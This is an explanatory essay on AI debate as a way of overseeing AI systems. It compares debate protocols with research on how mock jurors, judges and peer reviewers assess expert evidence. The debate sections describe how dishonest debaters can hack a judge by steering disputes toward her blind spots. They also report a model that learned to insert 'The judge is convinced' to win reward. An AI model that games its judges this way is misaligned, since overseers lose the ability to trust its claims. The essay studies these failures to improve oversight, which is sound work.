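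The theorem is about ideal debaters with unlimited computing power. It also allows a different judge program for each kind of problem, but human judges aren't designed for the problems they judge. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and say they don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels to a judge, a classifier that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. A later rerun, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, included a consultant that could reveal the same number of pixels. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell as the consultant became more capable but stayed steady under debate. However, debate barely did better than averaging the judge's verdicts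 over random sets of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mainly by making the judge's errors harder to exploit, and not by the narrowing that the theory describes.

### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem leaves out the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of a debate a judge has to read to decide it correctly.

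A procedure called cross-examination treats a computation as a network of simple logic gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. Alice, one of the informed parties, writes down the output of every gate. Bob, the other, either accepts the whole computation or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's choice of gate and the values Alice gave for that gate's output and two inputs.

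For a network of *s* gates, naming one gate takes log₂ *s* bits and checking it takes three more. The judge therefore needs 23 bits for a computation with about a million gates, and one more bit each time the number of gates doubles.

This is close to the best possible, because a judge needs at least log₂ *n* bits to decide a question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that every problem that debates of reasonable length can settle needs only a number of bits proportional to log *n*. (Even a slightly higher minimum would be hard to establish. Proving that some problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also settle that it requires a network of at least 8*n* gates, and the best known result of that kind is about 5*n*.)

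The debaters do the work instead of the judge. Alice writes a transcript as long as the computation, and Bob has to find the faulty gate among the million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds it.

### Errors that nobody can find

Real debaters don't always find the error in an opponent's argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which had come up when they had people debate in front of less expert judges. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debaters defending the wrong answer could build long, complicated chains of argument that the correct side couldn't rebut simply and concisely. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false and that the argument must therefore contain an error, but couldn't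 say where it was.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use prime numbers to illustrate the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Only one of these claims is false. A fast test can show Bob that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors, so he can't tell which claim to attack. If he picks one at random, he has a 999 in 1,000 chance of picking a true claim and losing the debate.

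In this case Bob could show the judge the fast test instead. The difficulty is with questions where the honest side has no such shortcut.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says the argument contains an error he can't locate, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. Being good at checking single steps doesn't help her either, because all the steps she is likely to see are correct.

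In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a claim where she thinks his probability is wrong. In the example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. That leaves a 0.1% chance of a factor in each range, or one expected factor in total, which fits his view that the number isn't prime. To beat him, Alice would have to show that he is badly wrong about a particular range, which requires knowing where the factor is. She doesn't know either, so she can't tell his estimates from the truth, a situation cryptographers call *computational indistinguishability*.

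The protocol lets an honest debater win with about as much computing power as the opponent has, which is much more realistic than assuming unlimited power. But it requires a stability assumption, roughly that the answer to the main question does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims.

The argument from 1,000 ranges is not stable in this sense. If the number is prime, the correct probability for every range is 100%, but Bob can still say 99.9%. The two estimates for each range differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet together they lead to opposite conclusions. An honest Alice would need a more stable argument, and the guarantee doesn't cover true claims that have none. UK AISI considers all current debate protocols, including cross-examination and prover-estimator debate, insufficient in at least one way.

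### Judges who make mistakes

The models so far assume that the judge always gets the last step right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) shows how theorists usually formalise this assumption. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and the aim is to solve hard problems with few questions to the oracle. A debate in such a model can only work out what the judge's answers imply, so if some of those answers are false, the debate can reach a false conclusion even when both debaters play perfectly.

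Suppose that the judge in the debate about the number of primes below one million makes only one mistake, which is to think that 91 (7 × 13) is prime. Alice says that there are 78,499 primes. Bob knows that this is one too many and challenges the half with the false count at every split, until only 91 is left. The judge thinks that 91 is prime, so she declares Alice the winner. The judge is right about 99.9999% of individual numbers but gets this debate wrong every time. Splitting the count allows a good judge to check a million numbers by looking at just one, but a dishonest debater can choose which number that is.

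This is the theory behind *judge hacking*, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting her errors. According to Carro and colleagues, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win debates in which each claim breaks down into smaller ones. Voudouris also says in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer the argument towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. Similarly, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued without an opponent learned during training to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

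Voudouris and his co-authors propose juries as a partial remedy for systematic errors. Whether a jury helps depends on how accurate its members are on the particular question and on whether they make the same mistakes.

Suppose five judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are, and the chance of that is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

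Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, a majority vote amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of being right, a panel of five is right about 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98%. If each has only a 45% chance, the panel of five is right about 41% of the time, and the panel of 101 about 16%.

Judges who do better than chance on average can still do worse than chance on some questions. For example, judges might be right 75% of the time on seven questions in ten and 25% of the time on the other three, where a common misconception misleads them. Each judge would then score 60% overall. A panel of five deciding by majority vote would score about 90% on the seven questions and about 10% on the other three, or 66% overall. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's overall score above 70%.

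That result assumes the questions arise by chance. If a dishonest debater can steer every dispute to one of the three misleading questions, a single judge is right 25% of the time and the panel of five only 10%, so adding judges lowers accuracy.

Juries therefore need members who make different mistakes. If one juror in five thinks that 91 is prime, the other four outvote him. But people commonly mistake 91 for a prime, and if 60% of the population does so, a majority of five randomly chosen jurors will be wrong about 68% of the time. Voudouris therefore presents juries as only a partial remedy, which helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated and can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

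Carro and colleagues, who have begun to test such panels, describe the 2026 paper as leaving four questions open: how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should discuss the case before voting, and whether to mix humans with AI systems. The paper also argues that a jury should be measured by how well it judges the worst claims a dishonest debater could bring before it, rather than by its average accuracy.

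Another approach changes the rules of the debate to tolerate some errors by the judge. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then overrule up to that fraction of the judge's answers. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

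In the dispute about primes, an honest Bob could overrule the judge's answer about 91 and rightly win. But a dishonest Bob could overrule a correct answer, for example by insisting that 97 is not prime. An honest Alice could then no longer establish that the exact count is 78,498. She could still defend the claim that there are fewer than 79,000 primes if Bob were allowed to overrule only 100 of the million answers. As in prover-estimator debate, the protection prevents honest debaters from establishing true claims that depend on every detail being right.

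UK AISI points out the more serious difficulty that the fraction of questions a judge gets wrong depends on which questions one counts. A judge might be wrong on one in 10,000 of the questions that people normally ask. But debaters trained to win may ask very strange questions, most of which could be among those she gets wrong. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters ask, but they still have to assume that the judge gets nearly all of them right.

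A commenter on UK AISI's post objected that nobody can measure the error rate on questions whose true answers are unknown. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Another was to keep increasing Bob's power to overrule the judge until the debates stop producing useful work, then reduce it slightly. That reply conceded that this sets the limit by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

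## Experiments with mock jurors and lay readers

In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand asked how a jury could choose between two experts when it lacks their knowledge. The legal scholar Valerie Hans takes up his question in a review of how jurors handle scientific evidence. Researchers can't answer it from real trials, because usually nobody finds out which expert was right. Psychologists therefore write their own trials, which volunteers called mock jurors read or watch before giving a verdict. The experimenters vary part of the expert testimony at random and see whether the verdicts change.

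Most of this research measures what persuades jurors, for example by varying only the expert's degree or manner, rather than how often jurors are right. Experimenters can measure accuracy by telling some jurors about a sound study and others about a flawed one, because the experimenters then know which testimony jurors should believe.

### Credentials and technical language

Jurors who can't follow an expert may rely on the expert's reputation instead. To test this, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people a video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, industrial chemicals he was exposed to at work. A biochemist testified for the worker and an epidemiologist for the company. The company's expert always had an excellent record and used technical language.

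The worker's expert varied in two ways. He either had degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or came from obscure colleges and had published much less. He also spoke either in plain words, such as "liver disease", or in terms like "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information. The share of jurors who sided with the worker was:

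| His expert's credentials | Technical testimony | Plain testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Impressive | 91% | 64% |
| Modest | 64% | 83% |

Impressive credentials seemed to help only when the testimony was technical. The apparent advantage of modest credentials with plain testimony was not statistically significant.

These percentages come from very few jurors. The group sizes and totals imply that 11 of 12 jurors sided with the distinguished technical expert and 10 of 16 with the obscure one. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a *p*-value of about 0.18, but the paper reports 0.001. The verdicts alone are therefore weak evidence. The jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the cancer differed more clearly. After technical testimony, they averaged 96% when the expert was distinguished and 49% when he was obscure.

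*Complex scientific testimony* concludes that jurors relied mainly on content when they could understand it. The experiment does not establish this, because it never varied the content. Jurors might have been just as impressed by a plainly worded account of a bad study. They remembered much of what they heard, averaging 7.3 out of 10 on a true-or-false test, but remembering testimony is easier than assessing it.

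Jurors also seem to give more weight to an expert's apparent motives when testimony is complex. In *The “Hired Gun” Effect*, mock jurors disliked and disbelieved experts who testified often for high fees, most of all when the testimony was hard to follow. The US National Institute of Justice reports an experiment by Schweitzer in which a forensic scientist's experience seemed to influence jurors more than scientific validation of the technique did. However, experience didn't seem to change their verdicts.

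These results don't show that jurors who look at credentials or fees choose badly. Cooper and colleagues gave the same words to a distinguished scientist and an obscure one, so credentials carried no information about who was right in their experiment, though they may carry a lot outside the laboratory. To measure how often jurors are right, experimenters have to put a mistake in the science they present.

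### Which flaws jurors notice

Take a psychologist who testifies that leading questions cause children to report things that never happened. Her study could go wrong in at least three ways:

- It has no *control group*. She asked every child leading questions, so she can't say how many would have made false reports anyway.
- It has a *confound*. She questioned the children in the leading-question group a month later than the others, so they had more time to forget.
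- It allows *experimenter bias*. The assistant who scores the answers knows which children heard leading questions and what result the psychologist hopes for.

In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), McAuliff and Duckworth tested whether people notice three flaws that can make a study show an effect that isn't there: a missing control group, a confound and experimenter bias. They had 223 jury-eligible people read about a child sexual abuse case in which a defence expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility. The study was either valid or had one of the three flaws. Participants rated the valid study above the one with no control group, but not above the studies with a confound or experimenter bias.

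McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) also found, in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, that mock jurors were better at noticing a missing control group than a confound. A missing control group may be easier to notice because many people learn at school that an experiment needs one. To spot a confound, a juror has to compare the groups and think of another explanation for the result.

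Jurors can also recognise weak evidence and then make little use of it. *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse* compared testimony based on research with testimony about "child sexual abuse accommodation syndrome", a clinical account of how abused children behave. Participants correctly rated the research-based testimony as stronger. They also rated the syndrome testimony above a third version, although both rested on clinical intuition. But these differences in ratings didn't consistently lead to proportionate differences in verdicts. Experiments that collect only ratings of the expert can therefore make jurors look more discerning than their verdicts are.

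*Limited not lazy* (Martire, Growns and colleagues, 2020) reports more encouraging results from seven pooled experiments on forensic evidence, with 746 participants. People found high-quality evidence more persuasive than low-quality evidence. But in some of the experiments, they didn't have to discover the weakness themselves. For example, some of the low-quality evidence came from an expert of low ability, or came with a ruling that it was inadmissible. Responding to such a weakness is easier than finding a confound in a description of a study.

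Martire and colleagues also compared people who accepted at least one implausible claim about vaccines, global warming or a flat earth with people who accepted none. Those who accepted such claims found all the evidence more persuasive, but the researchers detected no difference between the groups in how strongly they preferred good evidence to bad.

### Whether an opposing expert helps

Courts don't expect jurors to find every flaw unaided. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* (Albright, 2023) describes a common argument that judges should let juries hear unorthodox science because the truth will emerge when the two sides contest it. Proponents of AI debate similarly hope that the truth will emerge when AIs argue opposing sides.

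In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) varied the quality of the research that a defence expert presented in a written trial. Some mock jurors read only that expert's testimony. Others also read testimony from an opposing expert for the prosecution, who in one version specifically addressed the defence expert's methods.

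An opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at telling sound research from flawed research. They convicted more often when an opposing expert testified, even if that expert had not addressed the other expert's methods.

Suppose jurors believe 70% of experts with sound studies and 60% of experts with flawed ones. A useful opponent might lower only the second figure, to 30%. An opponent who causes general scepticism might lower both, to 50% and 40%, so that jurors reject more good experts as well as more bad ones.

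*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) came closer to testing how people choose between two experts. In the study, 192 students listened to a recorded trial about PCBs and cancer, then deliberated in 32 juries of six. One expert had a rat study that found a link, and the other had one that found none. One of these studies was sound, with a control group, a realistic method of dosing the rats and peer review, and the other lacked all three. The two experts had similar credentials and fees, and each side had the sound study in half of the trials, so a juror couldn't do well by favouring the worker or the company.

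In every trial, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, fees and past testimony. In half of the trials, the lawyer also pointed out what was wrong with the flawed study. The jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6:

| | Sound expert | Flawed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer points out the flaws, before deliberation | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Lawyer points out the flaws, after deliberation | 5.1 | 3.5 |
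| Lawyer doesn't, before deliberation | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Lawyer doesn't, after deliberation | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Jurors who heard about the flaws came to trust the sound expert much more than the flawed one, but only after discussing the flaws. This is a better result than Levett and Kovera's, because the jurors lost trust in the flawed expert without losing it in the sound one. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. For example, Salerno and colleagues used a lawyer's questions instead of a rival expert's criticism, and let the jurors talk to each other.

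Even so, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound study supported. About 20% failed to agree within half an hour, which leaves 12 or 13 that unanimously chose the wrong side. Among juries that reached a verdict, about half were right, as one would expect from guessing. With so few juries, the true rate could easily be 35% or 65%. "Right" here means siding with the better study, as the experiment didn't test whether PCBs cause cancer in people.

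The jurors' individual answers look considerably better. On a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one), they averaged between 15 and 18 both before and after deliberation. Yet so many juries reached the wrong verdict that quite a few jurors probably joined verdicts they privately doubted.

The jurors did pay attention to the science. About 80% of what they said about the experts concerned the substance of the testimony, and only 14% concerned things like credentials and pay. Yet juries that spent a larger share of their discussion on credentials and pay were more likely to reach the right verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who already favoured the sound study used these points to persuade jurors who couldn't follow the scientific argument. The evidence for the overall relationship is weak, with a *p*-value of 0.048 and a printed 95% confidence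 interval that includes zero. Credentials can also only help in this way if the jurors who raise them already favour the right side.

Most mock-jury experiments stop before deliberation. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites research suggesting that this matters little, since at most 15% of jurors change their minds while deliberating. But in *Science in the Jury Box*, jurors understood evidence about mitochondrial DNA better after discussing it. Jurors with more education also understood it better.

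### Judges as gatekeepers

Before a jury in a US federal court hears an expert, the judge must decide whether the expert's methods are reliable enough. The Supreme Court gave judges this task in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It suggested they ask, among other things, whether the expert's theory can be tested and how often the technique gives wrong answers.

In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges, who have far more experience of conflicting experts than jurors do. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rates.

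A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A method's error rate is how often it gives the wrong answer in cases where the right one is known. In *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023) quote a forensic witness who told a court that his error rate was zero. When asked how that was possible, he replied that the defendant had been convicted in every case he had testified in. A judge who understands error rates would see that this is not evidence of accuracy, since the juries may have convicted because they believed him.

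Someone who can't explain falsifiability may still recognise a bad study, so the survey doesn't measure how well judges choose. An experiment by Kovera and McAuliff tests this more directly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making science clear in court*, judges read about a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to present her own research on how seeing sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work. Depending on the version, the study was valid, lacked a control group, contained a confound or allowed for experimenter bias. Kovera writes in *Expert Evidence* that the judges were as likely to admit the flawed research as the valid research.

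*You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) reports that judges would have excluded most scientific testimony, whether valid or flawed. Only 17% would have allowed the valid testimony. Judges with scientific training gave higher admissibility ratings to the valid testimony, while those without it gave higher ratings to the flawed testimony. Training in research methods may therefore help judges in a way that years on the bench do not.

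Kovera found that lawyers often miss such flaws too. This limits how much cross-examination can help. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, a lawyer told the jury exactly what was wrong with the study, but a real lawyer would first have to notice the flaw.

### Predicting which findings hold up

Readers of science face a similar problem when they have to decide whether to believe a striking result. Large projects have repeated well-known experiments with new participants to see whether the original results recur. Researchers can score readers' judgments against the results of these *replications* instead of deciding the correct answers themselves.

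In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) gave descriptions of 27 social-science findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. Participants who saw only the descriptions correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was.

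The researchers expressed the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, the same kind of ratio that Goldman used for expert agreement, and explained it in words. Knowing it raised participants' accuracy from 9 to 17 points above chance. Participants didn't have to examine the data, because the researchers had already calculated the ratio. A reliable summary of the evidence can therefore help people who couldn't have produced it.

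These results probably don't carry over to a dispute about PCBs. Many social science findings concern ordinary behavior, which laypeople know something about, so they can sometimes judge a result well by whether it sounds plausible. Few people have comparable experience of rat livers. Nobody was trying to mislead these readers either, whereas each expert in a trial wants to win. A failed replication is also imperfect evidence that the original finding was false, so some correct predictions may have been marked wrong.

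### Features that make a bad explanation sound good

A credential may be a useful guide to whether a claim is correct, but some features of an explanation give no reason to believe it. People who rate an explanation more highly because of these features are making a mistake, even when the experimenters don't know which expert is right.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying. They described psychological phenomena and offered either a good explanation or a circular one that merely restated the phenomenon. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain areas, in a way that added nothing to the logic. People with no training preferred the good explanations, but the neuroscience made the bad ones much more satisfying to them. It also swayed students who had taken a course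 in cognitive neuroscience, but not experts.

Mathematics can have the same effect. For *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research described in two abstracts. He gave one of the abstracts an extra sentence with an equation that made no sense in context. Participants whose degrees were in fields other than mathematics, science or technology tended to rate the research more highly when its abstract included the equation.

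These additions make a text look more technical, much like the needless jargon that swayed judges in Liu and colleagues' AI debates. Making a text easier carries a different risk, which is that readers overestimate their own competence. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), Scharrer and colleagues had laypeople read articles written either for the public or for experts. Readers of the popular articles agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement and were less inclined to consult an expert. Such overconfidence can lead someone choosing between experts to the wrong answer, and it also removes their reason to look for help.

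Jurors seem to value a satisfying explanation more than an advanced degree. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three experiments with 1,853 participants, based on a real murder trial. In every version, an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door matched the defendant. Whether the expert had a doctorate or only a bachelor's degree had no consistent effect on verdicts, but how satisfying jurors found the explanation predicted how they voted. Each extra point of satisfaction on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88 in the first experiment and 1.53 in the second. For a juror with a 50% chance of voting guilty, one extra point would raise that chance to 65% in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

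Those figures are correlations. Jurors who already thought the defendant guilty may have found the testimony more satisfying because they agreed with it. In the second experiment, jurors found the same words less satisfying from a man with a bachelor's degree than from one with a doctorate, so satisfaction doesn't depend only on the explanation. And since every juror heard that the DNA matched, we can't tell from these experiments whether satisfaction leads people towards the truth.

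People can even feel that they understand something when nobody has explained it. Jones and Haga gave 291 people short reports of invented discoveries, such as stalactites that hum and desert rocks that melt when they touch water. Some reports said scientists understood and could explain the phenomenon, and others said they did not, but none contained an explanation. When a report said scientists understood the phenomenon, participants rated their own understanding about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. They also believed and trusted the report more, and were more likely to say they had received an explanation. It made no difference whether the report came from a local newspaper or an academic journal.

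It is reasonable to believe a discovery more readily when scientists can explain it, but not to feel that one could explain it oneself. In a second experiment, Jones and Haga repeated the test in a mock court hearing with 396 participants and found that the same effect increased the expert's credibility and the weight people gave to the testimony. Both experiments presented only one account of the science. When two opposing experts each claim to understand it, the effect might cancel out or make jurors more confident in whichever side they choose.

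An expert's own confidence is persuasive too, but people can learn to discount it. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) compared a witness who was sure of everything with one who was sure of some details and hesitant about others. At first, mock jurors found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both had made a mistake about a detail on which the second witness had hesitated, they found the hesitant witness more credible, because her confidence had better matched her accuracy.

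Laypeople can judge an expert's calibration if someone checks at least one of the expert's claims and tells them the result. A single checked claim is a very short track record, though, and it doesn't help if the second expert disputes whether the first made a mistake.

### What people already believe

A layperson's existing beliefs can also influence whom they consider an expert. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman presented Americans with fictional scientists who had doctorates and posts at leading universities. The experimenters randomly assigned each scientist to argue that the risk from climate change, nuclear waste or laws on carrying concealed handguns was either high or low. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when the scientist's position fitted their own cultural values.

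This supports Levy's suspicion that people use the recommended criteria to extend trust they already have. Participants could see that the scientists had excellent credentials, but gave those credentials less weight when they disliked the conclusion. Anderson's method of ranking experts by their qualifications would not settle a dispute between people who weigh credentials this way.

But the experiment doesn't show that the participants reasoned badly. Consider someone who is 90% sure of a claim and meets a stranger who is equally likely to be an expert who is right 90% of the time or an impostor who is right half the time. If the stranger endorses the claim, the chance that he is an expert rises to 62%. If he rejects it, the chance falls to 26%. Both figures follow from Bayes' rule, without any bias. A second person who is 90% sure of the opposite will reach the reverse conclusion about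 the same stranger by equally good logic. At least one of them started out wrong, and that person can't discover the error by judging experts by their conclusions.

People's prior beliefs affect how they judge both an argument and the person making it. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) found that people rate everyday arguments as better when they already believe the conclusion. A juror who arrives with a mistaken belief may therefore find the correct expert less qualified and that expert's argument weaker, even before hearing the other side.

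## Records of how often specialist reviewers miss errors

Many jurors miss a confound because they have never learned what one is. Peer reviewers, the specialists who assess research papers before publication, have learned this and often work in the field they are judging. The errors they still miss show how hard some claims are to check even with the right training.

### Errors planted in medical papers

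Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports. Neither affected how many errors they found.

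Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, describe a trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer was due to assess three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed roughly 70%.

The reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. If doctors can influence who gets the new drug, it may go to healthier patients and look better than it is. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

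A reviewer can miss most of the errors in a paper and still reach the right verdict, because one serious flaw may be reason enough to reject it. In an earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), reviewers in the untrained group found only 2.1 major errors on average at one stage, yet 76% recommended rejection. But every paper in the trial had serious errors, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect record. To distinguish good judgment from harshness, the experimenters would also have needed to send out sound papers.

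Journals usually ask several reviewers, which helps less than one might expect. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of spotting any given error, all three would miss it 34% of the time (0.7³), and together they would find about six errors out of nine. In practice, some errors are much easier to notice than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones and three reviewers find fewer than six.

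Reviewers may miss errors partly because they lack time. Those in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Lack of training seems to matter less. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-study package. Soon afterwards, the two groups found 3.1 and 3.0 major errors, about one more than the untrained group, but six months later the benefit was no longer apparent.

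Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which pools the evidence from ten trials, reports slightly more favourable results for error detection. In one trial, trained reviewers found 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has little confidence in those figures, and even the trained reviewers missed almost two-thirds of the errors. The trials mostly tested short courses for people who were already researchers, so they provide little evidence about the effect of years of training in statistics.

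Planted errors may be harder or easier to spot than real ones, but *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies. A reporting deficiency is the omission of information that the paper should have included, which isn't necessarily a mistake in the research.

Some of the reviewers' mistakes are systematic. In another experiment, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assessed a paper about a clinical trial. Its two versions described the methods identically, but the treatment worked in one and made no difference in the other. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with the positive result, gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it, according to the European Association of Science Editors' summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer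 review* (2010).

### Two committees reviewing the same papers

Experimenters who plant errors in a paper know which criticisms a reviewer should make. Nobody has such a list for ordinary submissions, but experimenters can still test whether a second set of reviewers would reach the same decision. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, has done this twice by sending about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees.

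In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the larger experiment of 2021:

| Outcome in 2021 | Papers |
|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 203 |
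| Neither accepted, or the authors withdrew | 580 |
| Total | 882 |

Two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on 23% of them. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Most of their agreement was on papers they both rejected. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

Agreement on 77% of papers puts only loose limits on the committees' accuracy, which could be higher or lower than 77%. Suppose every paper has a correct decision. When two committees disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 23% of papers, they are wrong about at least 11.5% on average. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every paper, an error rate of about 13% would produce the observed disagreement. But if both committees also wrongly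 rejected another 10% of papers for a shared reason, such as a dislike of negative results, they would still disagree on 23%, so comparing their decisions would not reveal the extra errors.

Cortes and Lawrence note that two committees would agree perfectly but choose badly if both selected papers by how many references they contain. They add that if a conference will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is rejected every time.

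Disagreement between committees isn't always a sign of error. In 2021 the organisers showed the senior reviewers responsible for the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of replies, the senior reviewers said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In other cases, Beygelzimer and colleagues report, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. Senior reviewers stood by their own committee in 45% of replies and said the other committee was right in only 7%.

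Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but rejected papers with higher scores tended to get more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The accepted papers had all scored fairly well, which makes a correlation harder to find, and citations measure influence more than truth.

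The growth of NeurIPS between 2014 and 2021 doesn't seem to have made its decisions less consistent. Feilian Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ICLR, another machine learning conference. Huang applied a statistical model to ICLR's public review scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimates that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over time. The model probably overstates reviewers' consistency somewhat. It estimated 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, but the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%.

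### Questions with a single right answer

Whether a conference should accept a paper is partly a matter of taste, but every question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has an answer key. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that specialists with doctoral training scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the field scored 34% even though they could search the web. Each question has four answer choices (*Lie to Me*, 2026), so guessing gives 25%.

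To compare these scores with the accuracy of a judge choosing between two experts, suppose that people either know the answer or guess at random. People who score 34% would then know 12% of the answers, and would score 56% if they had only two options. Specialists would know 53% of the answers and score 77%. This conversion is rough, because real test-takers can also rule out some options and fall for others, but it suggests that on questions like these, a non-specialist with a search engine and no expert to consult does only slightly better than a coin toss.

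AI models have since outscored the specialists on GPQA. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, when Artificial Analysis tested it. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning scores are too close to the maximum to tell the best models apart.

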